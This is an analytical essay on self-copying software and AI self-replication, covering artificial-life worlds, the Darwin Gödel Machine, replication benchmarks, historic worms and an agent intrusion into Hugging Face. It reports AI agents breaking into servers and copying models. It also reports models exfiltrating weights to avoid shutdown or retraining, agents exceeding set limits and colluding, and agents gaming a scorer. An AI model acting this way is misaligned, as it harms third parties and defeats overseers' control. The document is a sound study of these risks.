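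Two populations died out soon after their common programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that these programs had become too long to copy accurately. At his error rates, a program of 80 instructions makes a perfect copy 92 to 97 percent of the time, while one of 1,000 does so only 37 to 67 percent of the time. Most of the long program's descendants may therefore be damaged before selection can act on them.

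In Avida, the traced lineage eventually performed all nine rewarded functions, and the researchers had set no harder ones. None of these worlds has come close to matching the evolution of animals from single cells, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list how much complexity can arise in such systems as an open question. But these worlds were small and ran for a short time, so their results are weak evidence that a larger one would also stall.

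Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, which avoids the problem Ray had with long programs but also removes the copying errors that selection acts on. To evolve, a program on a real network would need another source of variation, preferably one that does not break nearly every program it changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can read a program, predict what would improve it and write a change that has a reasonable chance of working, whereas copying errors change code at random. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system, Evolution through Large Models, as using language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

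Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied this idea to AI agents that write software. The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for systems like these, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Their procedure begins with one simple agent and repeats a cycle:

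1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores have better chances, as do those with few offspring so far, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent's records from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a set of programming tests. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

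The offspring inherit modified versions of the code around the language model, including its tools and its way of working through a problem. The model itself stays the same. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tested problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The useful changes included editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

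The Polyglot result also shows that picking the highest scorer on a small test partly picks the luckiest agent, or the one best suited to those particular exercises. During the search, agents took at most 50 of the exercises, and the best one scored 38 percent on them. It scored 30.7 percent on the full set, while the first agent's score hardly changed. People who breed AI systems can be misled about safety in the same way.

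Much of the improvement was nevertheless real. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the SWE-bench agents, the first agent solved 19 percent of problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. With a different model, o3-mini, the evolved agent solved only 33 percent. Performance therefore depended on both the inherited code and the language model, which did not evolve. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents, which is very few by the standards of natural selection. The language model's existing knowledge of programming must have largely replaced the chance and enormous numbers of copies that Tierra relied on.

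### Is it still breeding?

Müller and colleagues, who see methods like this one as moving towards an ecosystem, stressed that the Darwin Gödel Machine also improves the agents' ability to improve themselves. Boudry, who disagrees because people still set the tests, liked a comparison that the AI model Claude had offered him, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is like a corn breeder and Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. (It's a good line, though somebody also chooses the antibiotic.)

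| Experiment | Source of variation | What does the copying | What decides which programs last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random errors | The programs | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Avida | Random errors | The programs | The same competition, plus rewards that researchers chose |
| Computational Life | Programs rewriting one another, and random errors | The programs, once self-copiers arise | Success at overwriting others |
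| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model's edits | The agents, when a fixed program selects them | Scores on tests that researchers chose |

Boudry is right about the system as Zhang and colleagues built it. An agent cannot alter the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents, and it reproduces only when its turn comes. But the system clearly has at least three of the five properties on Rana and Singh's checklist, because its code persists, something produces variants, and a benchmark favours some over others. It is a breeding programme with many of the parts an ecosystem would need. It mainly lacks the ability to start copies at any time and to act on the outside world.

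Later systems have changed some of those parts. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on whole family lines, while Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools as it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes another system, Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. None of this by itself lets an agent choose where it runs or how many copies exist. Müller and colleagues have a stronger case about a future step suggested by Zhang and colleagues, in which the tasks would evolve along with the agents. People would then no longer set each test directly, although they would still own the computers.

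For now, researchers run these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits running time and network access. The NESS doubts that this would be enough for a system prone to deception, which might persuade people that it was safe to release. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in their self-rewriting agents, and considered the work safe because the agents were sandboxed and models at the time had limited abilities. The second reason is weaker now because newer models are more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model the agents ran on. Unlike Tierra's programs, the agents were written in Python, which runs on ordinary computers.

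## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine copied their own code but not the language model that ran it. Other researchers have tested whether an agent can also copy its model's weights and get them running on another computer.

In an early report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a cluster of abilities that includes acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new problems in the outside world. Tests of self-copying can measure either ability or inclination. A model has the ability if it succeeds when told to copy itself, and the inclination if it tries without being told to. Most experiments have measured ability, which is enough to show a danger from misuse because a person who wants to release a self-copying AI system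 can give the instruction.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, breaks the ability into parts. According to AISI's *RepliBench*, a blog post about its set of replication tests, an agent would have to:

- obtain resources, meaning computing power or the money to pay for it;
- obtain its own weights, which their owner may be guarding;
- install and start itself on a new computer;
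- persist there, keeping its access and avoiding a return to human control.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the tests comes from which of these steps the experimenters did for the model.

### Copying to a computer that the experimenters provide

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models at Fudan University in Shanghai. They counted a trial as successful only if the agent created a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original.

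The researchers set up two isolated compartments on one server, each behaving like a separate computer. They started the agent in the first compartment, instructed it to replicate itself in the second and gave it the password, but didn't tell it how to proceed. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, install any missing software, and start the model and then the program around it. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list that came with the agent. At the end, they sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

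Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a Qwen model with 32 billion, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to do better.

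Each model had only ten trials, so the measured success rates are imprecise. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average has about a 35 percent chance of failing all ten trials (0.9¹⁰), so some of the other 21 models may also have been able to copy themselves. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 40 to 90 percent.

Pan and colleagues contrasted their result with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and rated the risk as minimal. They argued that the two companies had not got their models to do everything they could, and had published too little about their methods for anyone to check. The complaint is fair, and Pan and colleagues described their own agent in full. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because the companies tested separate steps, some of which Pan and colleagues made easy. For example,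 OpenAI's tasks included setting up a bitcoin wallet, while Pan and colleagues gave their agent a password.

The Fudan agent's weights were also in a folder next to its code, and nobody was trying to find or delete the copy. So the experiment provides good evidence about installing and starting a copy, but little about the other three steps. An earlier study of two models, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), used much the same definition of success. Its title is misleading unless the red line is a single working copy, rather than a population that can spread.

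Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose developers had published the weights. An agent that uses a company's private model over the internet can copy its own code, but the copy still sends its requests to the company's servers. If the company switches the model off, the original and all its copies stop working.

### Testing the steps one at a time

RepliBench covers more of the steps but doesn't test them as one continuous sequence. Its 20 families of tasks range from signing up for a cloud-computing account to setting up copies across a network of machines. AISI ran them in an isolated environment and simulated outside services where it could.

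AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of nine families. The score, called pass@10, counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of single attempts will pass about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52).

The models were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing what size of computer to rent. They did badly at setting up lasting copies from scratch and at extracting weights protected by realistic defences. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks and similar services use. AISI concluded that no model could yet do everything replication requires.

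If each task in the test is truly necessary for replication, a model that fails one probably can't replicate in the outside world, but a model that passes them all might still fail to carry them out in sequence. Failures are also hard to interpret, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others refused after identifying the environment as simulated. A low score can therefore come from a model that would not do the tasks, which is much less reassuring than evidence that it lacks the ability.

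AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives the period as "just two years", though it was closer to two and a half. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), stresses that the report describes "controlled tests, not real-world use", and AISI thought that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete many of them in order without anyone noticing.

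An average can hide how much the order matters. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of two early steps and 30 percent of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60 percent, but it gets through all four only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7 percent of the time. AISI found this sort of imbalance in 2025, with models strongest at obtaining computing power and money and weakest at installing and maintaining copies. (A patient agent could repeat a step that failed, as long as the failure did not alert anyone.)

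### Breaking in and copying in one test

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research made the Fudan experiment harder by not giving the agent access to the second computer (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They told the agent to break into that computer, install a model on it and start the model. The target was a server they had built, with a single weakness of a common type and no other defences.

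| Model | What it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
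| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The success rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in only 15 percent of the 82. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, especially for open models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

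The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months because Opus 4.6 could transfer the model and get it running, which Claude Opus 4 nearly always failed to do. Better hacking doesn't explain the rise, since the targets were easy and Opus 4 had already gained full control of them in all 36 of its runs.

The 81 percent figure also does not measure self-replication in the strict sense, because Claude installed a Qwen model instead of a copy of itself. The experimenters used Qwen because Claude's weights stay with its developer, Anthropic. Any further copies would have to come from that Qwen model, which succeeded 19 percent of the time when it attacked the same server. A forecast of how far the copies would spread should therefore use the 19 percent figure.

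Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. They set a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B against a second server with a different weakness, and it succeeded in 9 percent of runs. At a third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in 6 percent of the rest. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada through three successive servers, the last in India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it one instruction at the start, which each copy passed on to the next. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

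### Would the copies spread?

The reproduction number depends on these rates and on how many attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. If 9 percent of attempts succeed, a copy that makes eleven attempts leaves 11 × 0.09 = 0.99 new copies on average, and the population slowly shrinks. With twelve attempts it leaves 1.08, and the population grows. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so twelve attempts would fit into half a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

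A shortage of targets would probably stop such a program for now, though speed alone would not. Every attempt in the experiment targeted a server with a suitable weakness, no firewall or intrusion alarm, and the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. The instructions also named the server. If only one server in 500 met these conditions, a copy would have to find and examine about 5,600 servers to replace itself, and defenders look for searches on that scale. Air and colleagues didn't test this kind of search, and they think finding suitable servers is likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

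Even a growing population would not necessarily evolve. Each copy in the main experiment had the same weights as its parent. The agents set up their copies with different file locations and start-up scripts, but nobody has shown that later copies would inherit these differences or do better because of them. Selection is more likely to act on the instruction, because a copy that refuses its instruction leaves no descendants. Air and colleagues wrote the 22 versions of the instruction themselves, so their experiment was still a form of breeding. If agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on, the wordings that models obeyed most often would become more common.

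### The size of a model

An obvious objection to all these tests from people who defend networks is that an AI model is so much larger than an ordinary worm that someone should notice it moving. The Qwen3.5-122B copy was about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. The table applies the same ratio to a smaller model and to Kimi-K2, an open model with 1,000 billion parameters that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included in its tests. The table assumes a connection of one gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second.

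| What moves | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program | 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 gigabytes | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,000 gigabytes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

On a connection ten times slower, the largest model would take about 22 hours and the smallest 36 minutes. A company with a large private model can slow its theft much further by limiting how much data may leave the company's computers. If an alarm went off whenever more than 10 gigabytes left in a day, a thief would need 100 days to move 1,000 gigabytes without triggering the alarm.

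The objection is therefore strong for the largest private models but much weaker for small open ones, which can be transferred in minutes. Air and colleagues add that large transfers are routine in data centres that work with AI, so a single one may not look suspicious. In a minority of their successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights to the new server from a public website where the developer had published them, instead of sending them from its own machine. An alarm on data leaving that machine would have missed this.

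Running the model is harder to hide, because a copy uses the GPUs for as long as it runs, and their owner usually pays a lot for them. Qwen3.5-122B needed two data-centre GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while Qwen3.6-27B needed one, at $1 to $2 an hour. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, but Air and colleagues expect that to change as capable models shrink and more organisations install the hardware. Even now, the 27-billion-parameter model did better in their tests than the 122-billion-parameter one, although the two used different agent programs.

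The size of the largest models is therefore a good reason for developers to keep them private and monitor what leaves their computers, but size offers little protection against models that anyone can already download.

### Do models try without being told?

AISI's Trends Report, published in December 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, as Transformer also noted. Researchers have gotten models to try in the laboratory, but nearly always by giving them a strong reason to do so.

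Pan and colleagues gave one Qwen model a document saying that its system would be shut down and replaced by a new version because of the risk of self-replication. The model then copied itself to another machine, which they say it did without explicit instructions. That is literally true, but they had asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and making a copy is a fairly natural way to do that. In another scenario, they told the model to prevent anyone from stopping its program, and it arranged for the program to restart automatically. This shows that the model was able to avoid shutdown, but it isn't evidence of a wish to do so, because the model had been instructed to.

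The same researchers found more worrying behaviour when they made copying harder. The model deleted existing files when the target computer was short of disk space, and it shut down other services that were using the network connections it needed. Nobody had asked it to do either. A model can apparently do harm while copying itself even if a person gave it that goal.

Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They asked the agents to keep an AI service running smoothly as demand rose and fell. The agents worked in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many computers, where they could start more copies of themselves. Some models started far more than the task required, while others stayed strictly within the limits. Within a model family, larger models were riskier, but some of the most capable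 models behaved perfectly. Models that reasoned explicitly before acting tended to copy themselves less. Limited resources reduced copying in some models, but a threat of shutdown could bring it back, even when the instructions prohibited it.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) covers more than 20 agents under similar operational pressure. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in that study tried to copy themselves. The two studies seem to share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

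Ordinary management software also starts extra copies of an overloaded service, and an engineer might well have praised some of these agents. The excessive copying and the copying against orders matter more, because they show a model putting its assigned task above a limit that people had set. Liu and colleagues' newest experiment has harsher conditions, in which an automatic process regularly shuts down parts of the service to save resources. An agent trying to keep the service available often has to set up a new installation outside the one it was given to manage. This design more directly tests the difference between doing the job and escaping supervision, although escaping would still help the agent do its job.

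Other experiments have tried to induce a model to protect its own values. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with only 0.5 percent in the control condition. The difference shows that circumstances can make a model inclined to copy itself.

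Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry by citing tests in which AI models copied themselves without authorisation. These tests support Boudry's view that present models have no general drive to spread. They also give Müller and colleagues some support, because a job description or a few documents led models to copy themselves without any long period of blind selection. Instrumental convergence can explain this, because copying helped with whatever goal the model had.

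AI developers have given replication less weight in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release by itself. Both companies made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

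### How good is the evidence?

One criticism of several of these experiments is that success in a laboratory may mean little outside it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to judge such criticisms systematically. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication.

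Their review covers what the International AI Safety Report calls active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that get around human oversight. It does not cover passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise them. This passive kind is close to Estep's idea of instrumental succession.

Three of the authors independently rated each study on three kinds of validity:

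- Construct validity is whether the test really measures the property in question. A test of replication would lack it if a model could pass by recognising the exercise from its training data.
- Content validity is whether the test covers everything important about the property. A test that hands the agent a computer leaves out the need to obtain one.
- External validity is whether the result would hold elsewhere, above all in real use.

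On each, they rated a study as reasonable, as needing caution or as insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with any insufficient rating counted as "speculative". A study rated mostly as needing caution made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found, and one rated mostly as reasonable could make it "highly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the evidence and are not probabilities.

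Only two of the 19 studies, the Fudan experiment and RepliBench, concerned replication. The reviewers rated both as reasonable for construct validity and gave both a caution on the other two criteria. In the Fudan experiment, Pan and colleagues had found that models could replicate, which made the property weakly plausible. In RepliBench, AISI had found that models still lacked necessary abilities, which made it weakly implausible. Under the reviewers' rules, this tie makes the property "speculative". The reviewers found that a more generous rater would have reached "weakly plausible" overall, while a stricter one would have stayed at "speculative".

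This is a transparent way to reach a verdict, but here it makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. A model can install itself on a computer someone provides and still fail a bank's identity check. Uuk and colleagues themselves call the two studies complementary, and readers lose useful information if they let one cancel the other.

The rating is also out of date. The reviewers searched for studies up to August 2025 and assessed models released up to mid-2025. They noted that neither study showed an agent replicating repeatedly through a realistic series of obstacles. Air and colleagues have since shown copies making further copies, with a break-in each time, though still without real defences. If the same raters scored that experiment the same as the Fudan one, the count would be two to one, and the label might well move to "weakly plausible". The newest models in the Air experiment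 date from February and March 2026, so the best models now in use may already succeed more often than those it tested.

Uuk and colleagues note that their sample probably leans towards positive findings, because they chose studies partly for their influence and dramatic results attract more attention than failures. But none of the 19 studies scored well on external validity, and they doubt that responsible research on the most dangerous properties ever could. The most realistic test of replication would be to release an AI system on the open internet and see how far it spread. No careful researcher would do that, so evidence about real conditions has to come from accidents, attacks and the simpler programs that people have already released.

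## What self-spreading programs and AI agents have done on real networks

Accidents and attacks have already put many self-copying programs on the open internet. These were not planned experiments, and the records are patchy, but the programs had to find their own targets and survive efforts to remove them. The laboratory tests of AI models included neither difficulty.

### Four worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to disrupt the internet on 2 November 1988. He meant it to spread unnoticed. Each new copy checked whether the computer already had one and usually quit if it did, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he programmed one copy in seven to stay regardless. That was far too many, and copies piled up until the infected computers could do little besides run them.

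Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers running Microsoft's database software. It clogged networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed, although it carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything.

The Conficker worm infected several million Windows computers, starting in November 2008. It checked a list of web addresses for instructions, and the list changed every day. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out which addresses it would use and registered them first. Conficker's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. They released five versions in less than five months, used the worm to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, and then seem to have abandoned it.

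The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of code that programmers install in their own projects. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole passwords and keys from the computer and used them to add itself to other packages the programmer maintained. GitHub, which runs the library, removed more than 500 infected packages. A modified version of the worm appeared two months later.

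| Worm | Reach | Time to spread | Main harm | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About 6,000 computers, by a rough guess at the time | Hours | Overloaded computers | Researchers published repairs within days, and many sites disconnected |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 computers | Minutes | Jammed networks | It ran out of vulnerable computers |
| Conficker (2008) | Several million computers | Months | Spam and fake antivirus software | Updates and blocked addresses, though infected computers kept turning up for years |
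| Shai-Hulud (2025) | More than 500 software packages | Days | Stolen passwords and keys | GitHub removed the packages |

Slammer and Conficker both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, in Slammer's case six months earlier. Much of their spread was possible because people had not installed the updates.

### How Slammer ran out of computers

Slammer is the best case for studying how an outbreak grows, because several research groups were recording internet traffic at the time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

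The way the worm searched roughly explains that figure. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses, on average about 4,000 a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses (2³²), and if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable computers, one address in 57,000 was a hit. A copy would therefore find a new victim about every 14 seconds. When all the copies do this at once, the population doubles in 14 × 0.69, or about 10 seconds. (The real worm was a little faster, perhaps because there were more than 75,000 computers to find.)

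Growth slows as copies increasingly hit computers that already have the worm. If I is the number of infected computers and N the number of vulnerable ones, then:

new infections per second = r × I × (1 − I ÷ N)

Here r is the early growth rate. For a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, it is 0.69 ÷ 8.5 = 0.08 per second. The last factor starts close to 1 and falls to zero when every vulnerable computer is infected. The table starts with a single copy.

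| Time after release | Infected computers if doubling never slowed | Infected computers if 75,000 are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 205,000 | 54,900 |
| 3 minutes | 2,370,000 | 72,700 |

The two columns are the same for the first minute, so no one could have told from the early growth where it would stop. The real worm spread more slowly than the last column shows, because its copies sent so much traffic that they competed for bandwidth. It took up to ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable computers.

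People could not have stopped it in that time. At the early rate, a copy that ran for an hour would have found about 250 victims. To bring the reproduction number below 1, defenders would have had to delete copies within 14 seconds on average. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick, but by then the worm had reached nearly every computer it could infect. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's journal article, calls the human response "ineffective".

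Blocking Slammer also caused unusually little disruption, because the worm arrived through a network port that few essential services used. If it had used the port for web pages, closing that port might have done more harm than the worm did. Brown and Duguid's confidence that people can change a replicator's surroundings depends partly on this kind of luck.

Most worms have been far slower than Slammer. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. At that pace, a worm takes about eleven hours to spread from one computer to 359,000, long enough for people to notice and respond. AI agents that copied a model in Palisade's tests needed 30 to 60 minutes for each success, so they would spread at about Code Red's pace at best. They could not come close to Slammer's speed, because Slammer was only 376 bytes and fit in a single packet.

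### Has malware evolved without its authors?

The Slammer worm's routine for picking random addresses contained mistakes, so a single copy could reach only part of the internet. Every copy inherited the same mistakes, which left no variation for selection to act on.

Malicious software as a whole, however, has changed a great deal. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of its history to the replacement of one community of plants and animals by another as conditions change. He attributes the changes to outside disturbances, competition among malicious programs, and coevolution with antivirus software. The comparison fits the history, but malware is a poor example of blind selection because people wrote the new programs. Conficker's developers, for example, saw what the defenders had done and designed the next version to get around it.

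Some viruses rewrite their own code whenever they copy themselves, which looks more like mutation. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) explain in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that this changes only how the code looks, to evade scanners that search for known patterns. Each descendant does exactly what its ancestor did, so defenders who can recognise that behaviour can catch them all. Adami helped to create Avida, and Ször worked for the antivirus company Symantec. Attackers produced more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the three knew, people had designed every one. They wrote that, apart from a few failed attempts, self-evolving malware "has yet to appear".

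One reason is that random changes nearly always break ordinary programs, as Ray knew when he designed Tierra. In the self-published paper *Taking the redpill*, Sperl (2011) explains the problem for x86, the family of machine code that most personal computers used. Its instructions vary in length, nothing marks where one ends, and each operation is tied directly to the data it works on. A single wrong byte can therefore shift where the next instruction begins and turn what follows into nonsense. The processor is like a cook reading a recipe printed without spaces, who has to work out from each word where the next one starts.

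According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, x86 code tolerates changes in only a fraction of a percent of its length, while programs in artificial worlds like Avida survive several percent to tens of percent of mutations. The difference compounds over generations. If 30 percent of random changes to a program in an artificial world were harmless, it would have a 0.3⁵ = 0.24 percent chance of surviving five in a row. If half a percent of changes to an x86 program were harmless, its chance would be 0.005⁵, or about three in a trillion.

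Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could avoid this problem by copying whole pieces of working code from other software on the computer, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Such code is less likely to break the program and might occasionally help it. Their model was theoretical, and they supported it with a handful of accidents. In one, random damage to a copy of the CIH virus produced a version that could still reproduce but that most scanners missed. In another, a fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of viruses written in Word's own command language. Viruses had also infected worms, and some security products failed to recognise the combination.

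These accidents show that unplanned changes can help a program escape notice, but they do not show improvements building on one another over many generations, as happened in Avida. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that in 1994 the computer scientist Eugene Spafford found no evolution of function in computer viruses, and that he thought a virus able to evolve might have to be larger than the operating system it ran on.

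Spafford's guess about size now looks rather good. A language model that can rewrite programs may take up 27 gigabytes, about as much as a modern desktop operating system, but a program of that size no longer seems absurd. A worm that carried a language model, or had access to one, could rewrite its own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, instead of relying on chance changes.

Malware would still need time to evolve. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that it reproduces so quickly that it could go through tens of thousands of generations in weeks, about as many as a laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. But Slammer would have infected every vulnerable computer after about sixteen doublings. After that, new generations arise only when defenders clean some computers and leave them open to reinfection. A slow infection that defenders keep fighting,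 like Conficker, therefore gives selection more opportunity to act than one that is over in ten minutes.

Evolution might also make a worm milder. Slammer's copies sent so much traffic that they interfered with one another, and a version that sent less might have escaped notice for longer. Iliopoulos and colleagues think evolvable malware could be disastrous, but they accept that it may mostly evolve into harmless forms, as biological viruses often do.

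### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured the cybersecurity skills of several models running with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

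Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

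By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They had also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean.

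The agents were trying to pass an evaluation with 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but that they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

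#### Did anything copy itself onward?

OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no copy of a model running outside the company's own computers. The agents took credentials, data and code, and left a small script running on Hugging Face's workers that fetched commands and returned results. Hugging Face calls the attackers' control system "self-migrating", so some of the attackers' software did move around, but it could not devise new attacks by itself.

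Unlike a worm, which would have carried on without its author, these agents could act only while OpenAI's computers were running them. Many of their runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

That made the agents easy to stop, but for about two weeks nobody knew that they needed to be stopped. A monitoring alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same evaluation, and they judged that it could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It reported that it had shut down the model family by 23 July, but then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

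Messages and methods did spread among the agents. When one agent posted a working technique, others tried it, altered it and posted the results, and the shared notes outlasted the agents that had written them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained a trick for making a record show one command while the computer ran another. The spread of these notes comes close to several properties on Rana and Singh's checklist, because the notes persisted and varied, and the agents kept what worked and could act on their surroundings. But OpenAI's experiments launched the agents, which did not start new copies of themselves.

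#### What the training had rewarded

The incident also bears on the dispute between Boudry and Müller's group about how well human breeders can see what they are selecting. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and probing of off-limits computer systems had both increased over the training runs that contributed to the model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because the model reached the required result and the automatic grader did not detect how it had done so.

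This is the Volkswagen problem that Hendrycks described, in a real AI system. OpenAI chose which behaviour to reinforce at every step, so the model was domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, but it still acquired a trait that OpenAI did not want and did not fully notice. Boudry can fairly reply that the trait was a habit of cheating on tests, and that the records show no sign of a drive to survive or spread. Some agents even gave up their own chances of passing to run risky experiments for the others. That is hard to call selfish in the ordinary sense, though Hendrycks would point out that the group they helped contained no humans.

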